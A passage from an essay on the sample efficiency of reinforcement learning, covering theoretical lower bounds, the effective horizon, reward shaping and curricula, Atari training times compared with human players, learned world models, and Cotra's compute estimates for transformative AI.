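Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this can fail. If the weighted sum is off by about √(H/d), then in some environments any agent needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, even if it knows exactly where each action leads and only the rewards are unknown. The same happens when a weighted sum of the features identifies the best action perfectly and by a clear margin. An agent that can imitate an expert avoids this exponential growth, so the obstacle is the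 lack of guidance.

That left open what happens when the features give the values of the best policy exactly. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, found that an agent may still need exponentially many trials, in d or in H, whichever gives the smaller number. This holds even if the agent has a simulator that it can start from any state. In their construction, the best action's advantage over the others is exponentially small near the end of an episode, and random final rewards hide it. But exact features are enough for efficient learning when moves and rewards are both fully predictable.

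### Why games are easier than the worst case

A lower bound of this kind shows that every algorithm does badly in some environment, but the environments people care about may be much easier. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, examined this in 155 deterministic environments with horizons of 10 to 200 steps: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. A program enumerated every state of each environment, in some cases tens of millions, so that the researchers could calculate its difficulty exactly.

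"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" found that in about two thirds of the environments, an agent could play perfectly by choosing the action that would turn out best on average if it played randomly from then on. This is surprising because random play is usually terrible, but a good move often improves the average outcome even when the rest of the game goes badly. PPO, a popular RL algorithm, solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property within five million steps, but only 15 of the 51 without it.

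Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple algorithm on this finding. At the first step, it tries every action, plays randomly to the end m times after each, and keeps the action with the best average. It then does the same at the second step, and so on. If looking one action ahead is not enough, it tries every sequence of k actions before it starts to play randomly. Over a horizon of H steps, this takes

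H² × Aᵏ × m = H² × Aᴱ steps, where E = k + log_A m.

E, the *effective horizon*, replaces H in the exponent, so a long task with a small E can still be learned with a practical amount of training. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, where the player has three actions to get a chicken across a busy road, E is at most 10.2. The worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ training steps, while the formula with E gives roughly 200 million. PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across the environments that PPO solved, the estimate based on E was typically off by a factor of about 30, compared with 70 billion for the worst-case bound.

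For the twenty-digit lock, E is close to the full horizon, because random play after a correct first digit almost never opens it. If the reward were instead the number of correct digits, given at the end, it would come just as late, but a correct first digit would raise the average score of random play from 1.9 to 2.9. An agent could then find the whole code in about 10,000 attempts by comparing average scores. A late reward is therefore manageable if it reflects partial success. The original lock is hard because it gives no reward for partial success, even for nineteen correct digits.

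The pattern also holds in games that involve chance. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) changed the same environments so that each action had a 25% chance of repeating the previous one. In more than half of them, an agent could still play almost perfectly by choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. They also tested a neural-network version of their algorithm, which explores only at random. It succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed.

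This evidence explains why RL works in games but doesn't show that it will work elsewhere. Designers build games so that beginners can make some progress, and researchers tend to keep benchmarks on which their algorithms make progress. Random moves will sometimes get a chicken across the road in a game, but random actions will probably never get a company a sale. The effective horizon also doesn't account for generalisation between similar states, and calculating it requires listing every state, so nobody knows its value for running a company or a research programme. It depends on how the agent explores, so an agent that starts from a competent policy could face a much shorter effective horizon.

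### Making the reward easier to find

Developers have several ways to make a task less like the lock, and each requires something that may not be available.

*Reward shaping* adds rewards for progress, but a careless version can backfire. If a robot earns a point whenever it moves closer to a socket, it may step back and forth forever. The standard solution is to give each state a score Φ and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over an episode without discounting, these added rewards sum to the last score minus the first, so going in circles earns nothing extra, and the best policy stays the same as long as all final states have the same score. *Reward-Zero* (2026) computes such scores automatically by comparing a description of the scene with a description of the goal, and reports faster learning on robotic tasks.

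Clay and colleagues tested shaping on language models by training them to produce a particular film quotation. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model that already produced the quotation in about 3.5% of attempts made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The researchers then gave higher rewards to answers that needed fewer edits to match the quotation. They report that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach a model something it had practically no chance of producing before.

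This result is important because it shows that RL can produce behaviour the model did not already have. But the researchers needed the full quotation to count the edits. Likewise, for a mathematics problem, they gave partial credit for five components of a solution they already knew. On an unsolved problem, a developer would have to guess which steps lead towards a solution.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that adding more rewards to a task sometimes lowered the success rate. It also found that when a task has a necessary step that earns nothing by itself, such as picking up a key the agent needs much later, methods designed to discover such steps did no better than ordinary ones. Policies got worse as the gap between the step and the eventual reward grew.

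An automatic alternative is to reward each step for how much it increases the chance of eventual success. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this on a small language model that had to find a path through a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never succeeded, so its chance of success stayed at zero and no step received any signal. They then measured progress using stronger models that solved 65% or 85% of the graphs. At least half the steps received some signal, but the small model still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. A method that rewarded varied answers also failed.

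Training succeeded with a *curriculum*, in which the agent practises on easier tasks before or alongside the hard ones. When half the training problems were graphs with five branches of length five, the model learned those and then the large graphs, with no change to the algorithm. Other easy graphs did not help. The model learned to check only two branches before answering when the easy graphs had two long branches, and to look up the answer without searching when they had five very short ones. An easy task evidently helps only if it requires the same skill as the hard one. No curriculum would therefore help with the lock, because opening a lock with a three-digit code gives no information about another lock's code.

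Results on mathematics are less encouraging. In *POPE* (2026), mixing easy problems with hard ones sometimes caused interference, and strategies from the easy problems didn't guide the model on the hard ones. Long training on hard problems alone produced some success on only about 6% of them, and encouraging more random word choices did not increase the share. POPE instead starts the model partway through a solution by a stronger model, so the method works only when a stronger model is available. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems into easier forms and reports that up to 18.9% of them became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods, but this still left more than four fifths unsolved.

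*Self-play* produces a curriculum automatically. A program new to Go would almost never beat a professional, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. Against a copy of itself, as in AlphaZero's training, it wins about half its games from the start, and its win rate stays near half because its opponent improves with it. Self-play needs a contest with a clear winner, whereas proving a theorem or developing a vaccine involves no opponent that improves at the same pace. Players may also cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last one but loses to an older one.

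A *curiosity bonus* rewards the agent for reaching states that are new to it, which extends the counting method to environments with too many states to count. It can work well in a maze, where new places lead to more new places. In the silent lock, every wrong code is equally new, so the bonus only keeps the agent from trying the same code again. The agent may also spend its time on worthless novelty, such as a screen of random static, which is always surprising.

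Language models need some push of this kind because RL tends to narrow what they try. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that as a model concentrates on correct answers to the problems it can solve, it also settles on fewer different answers to the problems it can't, where it needs variety. The proposed remedy is a bonus for final answers the model has rarely given, based on the same principle as the bonus for tables. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), the bonus depends on how unusual an answer looks in the model's internal activity. After ordinary RL, a model can be less likely than before to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and this bonus removed that loss.

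Such bonuses compete with the real goal. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) warns that on hard problems a model can produce different answers much more easily than correct ones, so training may favour variety for its own sake. Its method therefore caps the bonus, reduces it over time and gives it only for correct solutions. These limits are sensible, but a bonus for correct solutions cannot help a model find its first one. Variety also does not guarantee better results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposed research ideas and received a reward based on how well they worked when a computer ran them. Adding a reward for diversity kept the ideas varied but did not make them work markedly better.

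### Exploring which tasks to learn

All of these methods assume that someone has chosen the task. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that a generally intelligent system must explore both to find good solutions within an environment and to find new tasks across environments. Ideally, the new tasks are at the edge of its abilities, because it learns little from tasks that it has mastered or that are far too hard.

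Jiang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers questions, books taxis and buys products online. Its developers could train it in a simulator with a fixed range of websites and requests. However well it explored that simulator, it would never meet a request that the simulator can't represent, and it would fall behind as products and events changed. The researchers say that supervised learning on a fixed collection of text has the same weakness. Developers have since added RL to the training of language models, but a fixed set of mathematics problems is still a static environment in the researchers' sense.

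They define one system as more general than another if it performs adequately on more tasks and does at least as well on the tasks the other can do. They use "general intelligence" to mean a system that keeps becoming more general in this way. This definition almost automatically implies that the system must keep finding new tasks. Someone who only wants a system that can do today's jobs as well as a person could reject the definition, and might need only a very broad, fixed set of tasks. The more practical argument, that a system's range depends on the range of its training data, does not rely on the definition.

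Exploring tasks also makes training longer. To find out whether a new task was worth choosing, the system has to train on it and see whether its other abilities improve. One trial in the search for tasks may therefore include thousands or millions of ordinary episodes. The search also has a credit-assignment problem, since an ability that appears after a hundred tasks might be due to any of them.

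## Training time in games, compared with human learners

Games provide the best record of how long RL takes in practice, because a computer counts every step and people can play the same games. Researchers usually measure experience in Atari games by the number of frames. The games run at 60 frames a second, so 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play.

### Years of play

In 2015, DeepMind presented DQN, an agent that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score. It estimated how much reward each joystick action would lead to and mostly chose the best one. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains the scale used to grade it, where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional games tester's score. DeepMind trained a separate network for 200 million frames on each of 49 games. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) puts the total at about 5.2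 years of play, and later agents used far more.

| Agent | Training experience | Years of play | What it could do at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million frames on each of 49 games | 0.1 per game, 5.2 in all | Human-level scores on many of the games |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 4.9 million games of Go | about 560, at an hour per game | Beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0 |
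| AlphaStar (January 2019) | Up to 200 years per agent | 200 | Beat two StarCraft II professionals 5–0 each |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Ten months of self-play | 45,000 | Beat the world champions at Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 characters |
| Agent57 (2020) | 78 billion frames on the slowest game | 41 for that game | Beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games |

The figure of one hour per game for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, is a rough guess at how long a human game takes. AlphaStar's 200 years of play do not include the human games it first learned to imitate.

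OpenAI Five had by far the most playing time of the agents compared here. It played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and made about 20,000 decisions in a typical match. OpenAI reports that it played an average of 250 years of the game per day during training. A professional who played eight hours a day for ten years would have about 3.3 years of continuous play, less than 1/13,000 of the agent's total.

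*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent also won 99.4% of 7,257 online games against the public, though people had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Even this much training covered only part of the game. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy, and the reward included extra points for actions such as collecting resources. OpenAI also spent several weeks training with up to 25 characters. Agents trained this way reached about the 95th percentile of players, but they were not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the final.

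Agent57's 41 years of play were spent on its slowest game, Skiing. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agent passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or 2.6 years of play, per game. In Skiing, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the player gets the total only at the bottom of the slope. To connect an early mistake with that final score, the agent needs a discount factor very close to 1. This makes its estimates noisier, so it needs more runs to average out the noise.

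Much of this experience turned out to be unnecessary. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an agent that passed the same benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, about 75 days of play. MEME trained all 32 of its policies on each stretch of play, not just the policy that had produced it. It also reused stored experience more often and spread the effect of rare rewards through its value estimates faster. On Skiing, it needed 721 times less experience than Agent57. The rules and rewards had not changed, so most of the 41 years were due to the algorithm rather than the difficulty of the game.

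### How fast people learn

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) paid 127 people to play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. None had played their game before, and the researchers told them only which keys to use. In every game, people took a few minutes to pass the score that an improved version of DQN had reached after 115 hours. In three of the four, they reached the professional tester's level within the 15 minutes. In two, they did better than the agent had after 920 hours.

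The researchers chose those two games because people were known to do better at them than the agent, and the other two because the agent eventually did better than people. The learning curves also make people look somewhat better than they were, since they show each player's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average over about 20 games. Neither point comes close to explaining a gap between minutes and hundreds of hours.

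A larger experiment found the same thing in less familiar games. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, had 300 people play 90 simple games with several levels each. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

which rewards both getting far and getting there quickly. The improved DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. The agent won the first level as quickly as people did, but needed 250,000 steps to complete the first two, and never solved the other three. People usually finished a whole game within 1,000 actions, a point at which agents of this kind are still pressing buttons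 at random.

### The disguised game

People, however, bring prior knowledge to a new game. Someone who sees a ladder, a key and a door already has a good idea of what to do. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this knowledge helps by changing what things looked like in a game without changing the layout, the rules or the shortest solution. The player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, and got no score along the way. A different group of 120 people played each version.

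| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these disguises together | 20 | 40 |

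With every disguise in place, people took about 20 minutes, roughly eleven times as long, and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to more than double the pay to get enough people to finish, so the 20 minutes may understate the difficulty. Changes to the physics mattered less. Turning the screen so that things fell sideways or reversing the arrow keys each raised the time to about 3 minutes.

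The most general knowledge helped players most. Hiding what the objects were slowed players less than hiding that there were any objects, because players could still head for a visible block. Tsividis and Pouncy's group had found something similar in the Atari game Frostbite, where blurring the birds and fish made no significant difference to first-game scores, but reading the instruction manual raised the average from 356 to 1,848. The two results conflict on whether recognising particular objects helps at all, possibly because Frostbite's birds behave nothing like real ones.

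Disguises could also slow people down by making the screen more confusing. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained an RL agent on a smaller game with similar disguises. The agent took about as long with most of them as without, as expected of a learner with no prior knowledge. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Its network was of a type that treats similar patches of an image alike, so it did have some built-in knowledge. These training times are averages over successful runs only.

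The prior knowledge that the disguises removed does not account for the whole gap. People made roughly 3,000 key presses a minute in the smaller game, and at that rate 20 minutes in the fully disguised game would be about 60,000. The agent needed about 4 million actions for the smaller game, which was much easier. Players of the disguised game could still rely on gravity and the arrow keys working as usual, and they knew that a game has a goal and that they should remember where they had died. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they struggled to finish the game, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

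Comparing a person with an agent that starts from zero is therefore uneven. A twenty-year-old has been awake for over 100,000 hours and has also inherited the results of evolution, so DQN's 39 days per game are short by comparison. But the person can use that experience in every game and outside games, while DQN started again for each game. The comparison mainly shows how much experience an agent needs when it has to learn everything, including how to see, from a single game's reward.

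Prior knowledge can also make people play worse. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Practising inside a prediction

An agent can make up for some of its missing knowledge by learning how the game works. Tsividis and Loula's group built an agent called EMPA that represents the rules of a game as a short program, revises them when something unexpected happens, and plans by simulating what would happen next. It explores by deliberately touching unfamiliar objects to learn what they do. EMPA learned with an efficiency within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. When the researchers replaced this directed exploration with random exploration, EMPA failed badly in many of the games.

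EMPA's result is impressive, but it depended heavily on information built into the system. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and it wrote its rules in the same language that the designers had used to write the games. With ten kinds of object, that language still allows more than 10³⁷ possible games, but the right one is always among them, whereas nobody has such a language for running a company.

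A *learned world model* replaces the hand-made language with a neural network that learns to predict the environment. Training typically repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays the real game for a while and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. The network learns from these records to predict the next observation and reward from the current observation and action. Most versions predict a compressed summary of the screen instead of every pixel.
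3. The agent practises inside the prediction. Starting from a stored moment, it picks an action, the network predicts the result, the agent picks another action, and so on. RL then adjusts the policy using the predicted rewards.
4. The agent returns to the real game with the improved policy. It reaches new situations, and the records of these correct the network where it was wrong.

This saves experience in two ways. Every real step improves the model, even when the reward is zero. The agent can also use the model to practise many times from each stored moment. Practising for 15 steps from each of 100,000 real moments gives it 1.5 million steps of practice, and it can repeat this with different actions.

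Practice runs have to be short because prediction errors build up. If each prediction has a 1% chance of going seriously wrong, a 15-step run has an 86% chance of staying accurate, but a 500-step run has less than a 1% chance. So the agent stops early and uses a value function to estimate the rewards that would follow. A policy may also learn to exploit the network's mistakes, as a driver might learn to drive through walls in a simulator that allows it. A network trained on data with no rewards has no basis for predicting one, so a world model would not help an agent open the silent twenty-digit lock.

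### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of such methods, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives this as 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. The usual human reference is a professional tester who also practised each game for about two hours, so the agent and the human have, unusually, had about the same time with each game.

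EfficientZero, published in 2021, was the first agent to do well by this measure. It learned a world model and used it to search ahead before each move. Its mean score across the games was about 190% of the tester's, and its median was above 100%. In 2023, BBF came close to human level on a typical game without a world model. It used a larger network, trained on each stored step many times, and periodically reset part of the network to avoid getting stuck on what it had learned early on. The Dreamer agents train inside a world model but don't search when they act. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 125% and a median of 49% for DreamerV3, the 2023 version, and 156.6% and 71.3% for its own agent, which gives extra weight to whatever is moving on the screen.

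The mean and the median differ so much because a few games dominate the mean. Each score is

(agent − random play) ÷ (tester − random play)

and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference values. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 and the tester 12.1, so DreamerV3's score of 82 counts as 683%. In Alien, the reference values are 227.8 and 7,127.7, so its 1,118 counts as 13%. An agent can therefore have a "superhuman" average while it plays many of the games badly.

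Results from 2026 show the same unevenness. On Alien, the best agent in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), an extension of BBF, scores 1,204.5, about a seventh of the way from random play to the tester's score. *NASDAQ* (2026) presents a method that beats DreamerV3 on Asterix and Breakout but scores 35 to DreamerV3's 398 on Bank Heist. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) uses a single model for all the games and reports a human-normalised score of 110.4%, close to the 114.2% that an earlier method scored in the paper's own rerun. Its approach reduces model size more than it reduces the experience needed. None of these agents has a higher median score than EfficientZero had in 2021, although they don't use its search.

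Reaching the tester's level is also easier than it sounds. The players in the 2017 experiment often did so within 15 minutes, so an agent that takes two hours may still be learning several times more slowly than a person. That gap is far smaller than a factor of several hundred, though, and the claim that RL inevitably needs months of play is wrong for games like these.

### What the savings depend on

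These methods need less experience but use more computation on each step of it. Mixture-of-World Models took about 3.5 hours on consumer graphics cards to learn from under two hours of play. The extra computation is well worth it for a robot, but may not be for an agent learning Atari games. An emulator can produce more frames with very little computation, so learning from fewer frames doesn't always reduce the total computation needed.

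The two hours also cover only the final training run. Researchers first try many designs and settings, and those trials use experience too. A hundred trials on one game would take about 185 hours of play. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a company that trained on its real customers would have to pay for every trial. Some agents also have to be adjusted for particular games. In Freeway, the chicken-crossing game, an agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets across within the two hours, so the DyMoDreamer researchers made their agent's choices much less random in that one game. This small change relied on a person knowing what was wrong.

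It is less clear whether the savings extend to longer and harder games. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that such a tight limit encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy, and probably prevents any real learning in the hard ones. Their own agent, which had to master all 57 games, needed nearly a thousand times the Atari 100k allowance for the slowest one. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, which takes a long chain of steps, but it needed tens of millions of actions. World models can therefore help in longer tasks, but they usually need more than two hours of play.

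### A critique from 2018

People were making much the same arguments about RL before most of these agents existed. Irpan (2018), a robotics researcher at Google, believed in the method but was tired of the hype. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, he estimated that when people asked whether RL could solve their problem, "no" was the right answer at least 70% of the time.

Alex Irpan's first complaint about deep reinforcement learning was sample efficiency. Rainbow, the best Atari agent he knew of, needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach a median score of 100% of human performance across 57 games. EfficientZero later reached that level with two hours of play on 26 games. His complaint is therefore out of date for easy games, but it still holds for tasks like Skiing and wherever experience is hard to collect.

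Irpan also pointed out that ordinary planning with a perfect simulator often beat RL. Learned world models have addressed much of this problem by giving RL agents a model to plan with. In 2018, Irpan wrote of this approach, "Everyone wants to do it, not many people know how," but many people now know how to do it, at least for Atari.

He found it hard to name practical uses of RL. This is now the most outdated of his complaints, since developers routinely use RL to train language models. They use it essentially as he had suggested it might work best, as a final adjustment to a system that has already learned by faster means.

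Irpan's complaints about reliability have held up better. He described a simple pendulum task in which three of ten identical runs failed through bad luck alone, and he cited a warning that five runs may be too few to show that one method beats another. Papers still commonly use five runs. In the 2026 extension of BBF, the new agent beats BBF by 112 points on Alien, but its scores across runs have a standard deviation of 221. *NASDAQ* reports an average score of 4,880 for its method on Battle Zone, with a 95% interval from 2,484 to 9,086.

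Rewards are also still hard to design. In one of Irpan's examples, a robot arm was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to tip the block over. Atari avoids this problem because every game comes with a score. The gains in sample efficiency since 2018 don't help with tasks that lack one.

Irpan's remaining complaint was that an agent trained on one game gets good at that game and nothing else. Faster learning does not solve this, but at two hours per game, training from scratch on another game takes much less time than it did.

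## Estimates of the training that general intelligence would need

Researchers can count the steps a game agent took to learn its game, but they have no such count for general intelligence, so any figure for it has to be an extrapolation. Some estimates start from the human brain and the evolution that produced it, and others from how quickly language models improve with more reinforcement learning.

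### Evolution as a training run

Natural selection works somewhat like reinforcement learning, with surviving offspring as the reward. If evolution counts as a training run, it has used all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

The best-known estimate of this kind is from 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a *transformative* model with the methods of the time. She explained to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that such a model would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. It could be somewhat less capable than a person overall, so her target is close to general intelligence but not the same thing. When she announced the estimate in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the numbers were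 still changing.

Cotra measured computing in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a research group's summary of her report, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. Neurons have existed for about 1.2 billion years, or 4 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Her median estimate of 10⁴¹ operations implies about 3,000 operations a second for each animal:

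10²¹ × (4 × 10¹⁶) × 3,000 ≈ 10⁴¹

This is the *evolution anchor*. The *lifetime anchor* counts only the computation one brain performs as it grows up. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, assuming that each synapse fires about once a second and each firing counts as one to ten operations. Over 30 years, that adds up to about 10²⁴ operations. The two anchors differ so much because the lifetime anchor assumes that developers can write down the learning algorithm a baby is born with, while the evolution anchor assumes that they have to repeat the whole search for it.

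Training Google's PaLM language model in 2022 took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a human lifetime's worth, and the model did not transform the economy. Human designs also tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Cotra therefore raised the lifetime anchor to a median of 10²⁸ operations.

Three more anchors start from a model that performs roughly as many operations per second as the brain and estimate how much data it would need. The answer depends mainly on the *effective horizon length*, which in Cotra's usage is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. (Laidlaw's "effective horizon" is a different quantity.) A language model can check its guess after every word, a StarCraft agent waits ten minutes to find out whether it won, and an animal waits years to find out whether it reproduces. Each wait yields one data point, so

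total operations ≈ operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

and long horizons make training far more expensive. A *genome anchor* also assumes a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median estimate (operations) | Cotra's weight | Years to reach it at recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 |
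| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% | 10 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 11 |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 14 |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% | 19 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 26 |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

### Closing the gap

The last column of the table is a rough extrapolation from one large training run. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, but Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reports that xAI trained its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, on 200,000 chips. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for three months, the total was about 6 × 10²⁶. The evolution anchor is 170 trillion times larger. Between 2022 and 2026, the computing used in the largest runs grew roughly twelvefold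 every two years, or 3.5 times a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take

log(1.7 × 10¹⁴) ÷ log 3.5 ≈ 26 years.

If the largest runs are already ten times bigger than Grok 4's, this falls by about two years.

The growth rate is very unlikely to last twenty-six years, because much of it came from spending more money. Cotra's corrected figure for 2020 was nearly 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. At that price, the evolution anchor would cost about $10²³, or a billion times the world's annual economic output. Cotra assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. With a GDP of $30 trillion, those limits allow about 3 × 10³⁵ operations. That is enough for the medium-horizon anchor but about 300,000 times too little for the evolution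 anchor. Economic growth would narrow the gap a little, and better algorithms would have to close the rest.

Algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when they actually became about 200% more efficient. If a threefold gain every year since 2020 also applied to the evolution anchor, the 26 years would shrink to about 11. It probably doesn't apply in full, because the gains come from making existing kinds of training more efficient, whereas the evolution anchor is supposed to cover the search for a way of learning that nobody has found yet.

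Cotra has revised her forecasts several times. In 2022, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she had come to think that a model might only need to automate AI research to be transformative, and that it could learn to do this largely from short tasks. She had seen little evidence that machines could learn new skills as efficiently as people, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research within the year, according to a summary of her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. Within two months, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

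These revisions show that a forecast can change by a decade because the forecaster has changed her mind about which abilities matter, with no new information about evolution. Cotra never gave the evolution anchor more than a tenth of the weight, so the revisions don't show that 10⁴¹ was wrong.

### Inefficiency, luck and the genome

A more direct search for intelligence might need far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations. Evolution selected for reproductive success rather than intelligence, and nearly all the computation in the estimate took place in tiny animals that used their nervous systems to find food. Mutations are also undirected, whereas a gradient gives the direction in which to change every weight in a network. Each animal's life provides very little information about its genes, only how many offspring it left.

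The genome anchor assumes that developers have to find something the size of a genome, but can search for it about as efficiently as they train ordinary networks. On this estimate, the search would take 10³³ operations, a hundred million times fewer than evolution, though the efficiency is assumed rather than measured. Cotra told Filan that she gave the anchor less weight because nobody builds models this way, and because similar attempts, such as automatic searches for better network designs, had not worked very well.

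Evolution's results are also hard to beat. In Cotra's comparison, an eye has far more resolution than a camera and costs much less to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but they are much more expensive to manufacture. An inefficient search can still find excellent designs if it has a billion years. Evolution's inefficiency is thus a good reason to expect the true requirement to be lower than 10⁴¹, but we can't infer from it whether the difference is a factor of ten or a trillion.

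The estimate is also too low because it ignores a selection effect. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. Suppose that only one in a million planets with animals ever produces a species that can ask the question. Its members would still see a single successful history and count only their own planet's computation. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would have to expect a million failures for each success, which would raise the computation needed from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ and add 11 years to the extrapolation.

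Shulman and Bostrom found that evidence from other species weakens this objection. Octopuses and crows became clever independently of us, and our last common ancestor with the octopus had at most a very simple nervous system. The selection effect guarantees only that we will find intelligence among our own ancestors. So evolution probably doesn't need much luck to produce an animal that can solve puzzles and use tools. But only one lineage went on to develop science, and that may have taken much more luck. The strength of the objection also depends on unresolved questions about how observers should reason from their own existence.

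In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that the human genome is too small to contain a trained network. He is responding to people who defend the slow learning of AI systems, often by saying that evolution was the human equivalent of pretraining and that a baby therefore starts with a trained network. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the largest language models take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, the genome holds less than one gigabyte.) The genome also can't specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good *loss functions*, the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce, and that the equivalent of training the weights happens within each person's life.

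This is a strong argument against the idea that babies inherit a large store of knowledge, but it does not show that what they do inherit would be easy to find. The code for the twelve-digit lock holds only 40 bits, yet finding it by trial and error takes thousands of years. A short learning algorithm could be just as hard to find, although developers, unlike someone guessing the code, can study brains and reason about what would work.

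Patel's argument also makes human learning look more impressive. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, against tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a leading language model. A larger network alone would not close this gap. The standard scaling law for pretraining has the form

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. In a well-balanced model, the parameter term is about 0.8 times as large as the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1.8 without raising the total error. Since β is about 0.28, this allows D to shrink by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or about 8. Patel gives a factor of about ten. Either figure is tiny compared with a gap of nearly a million, so the lifetime anchor is realistic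 only if someone finds a substantially different way to learn.

### The cost of a world

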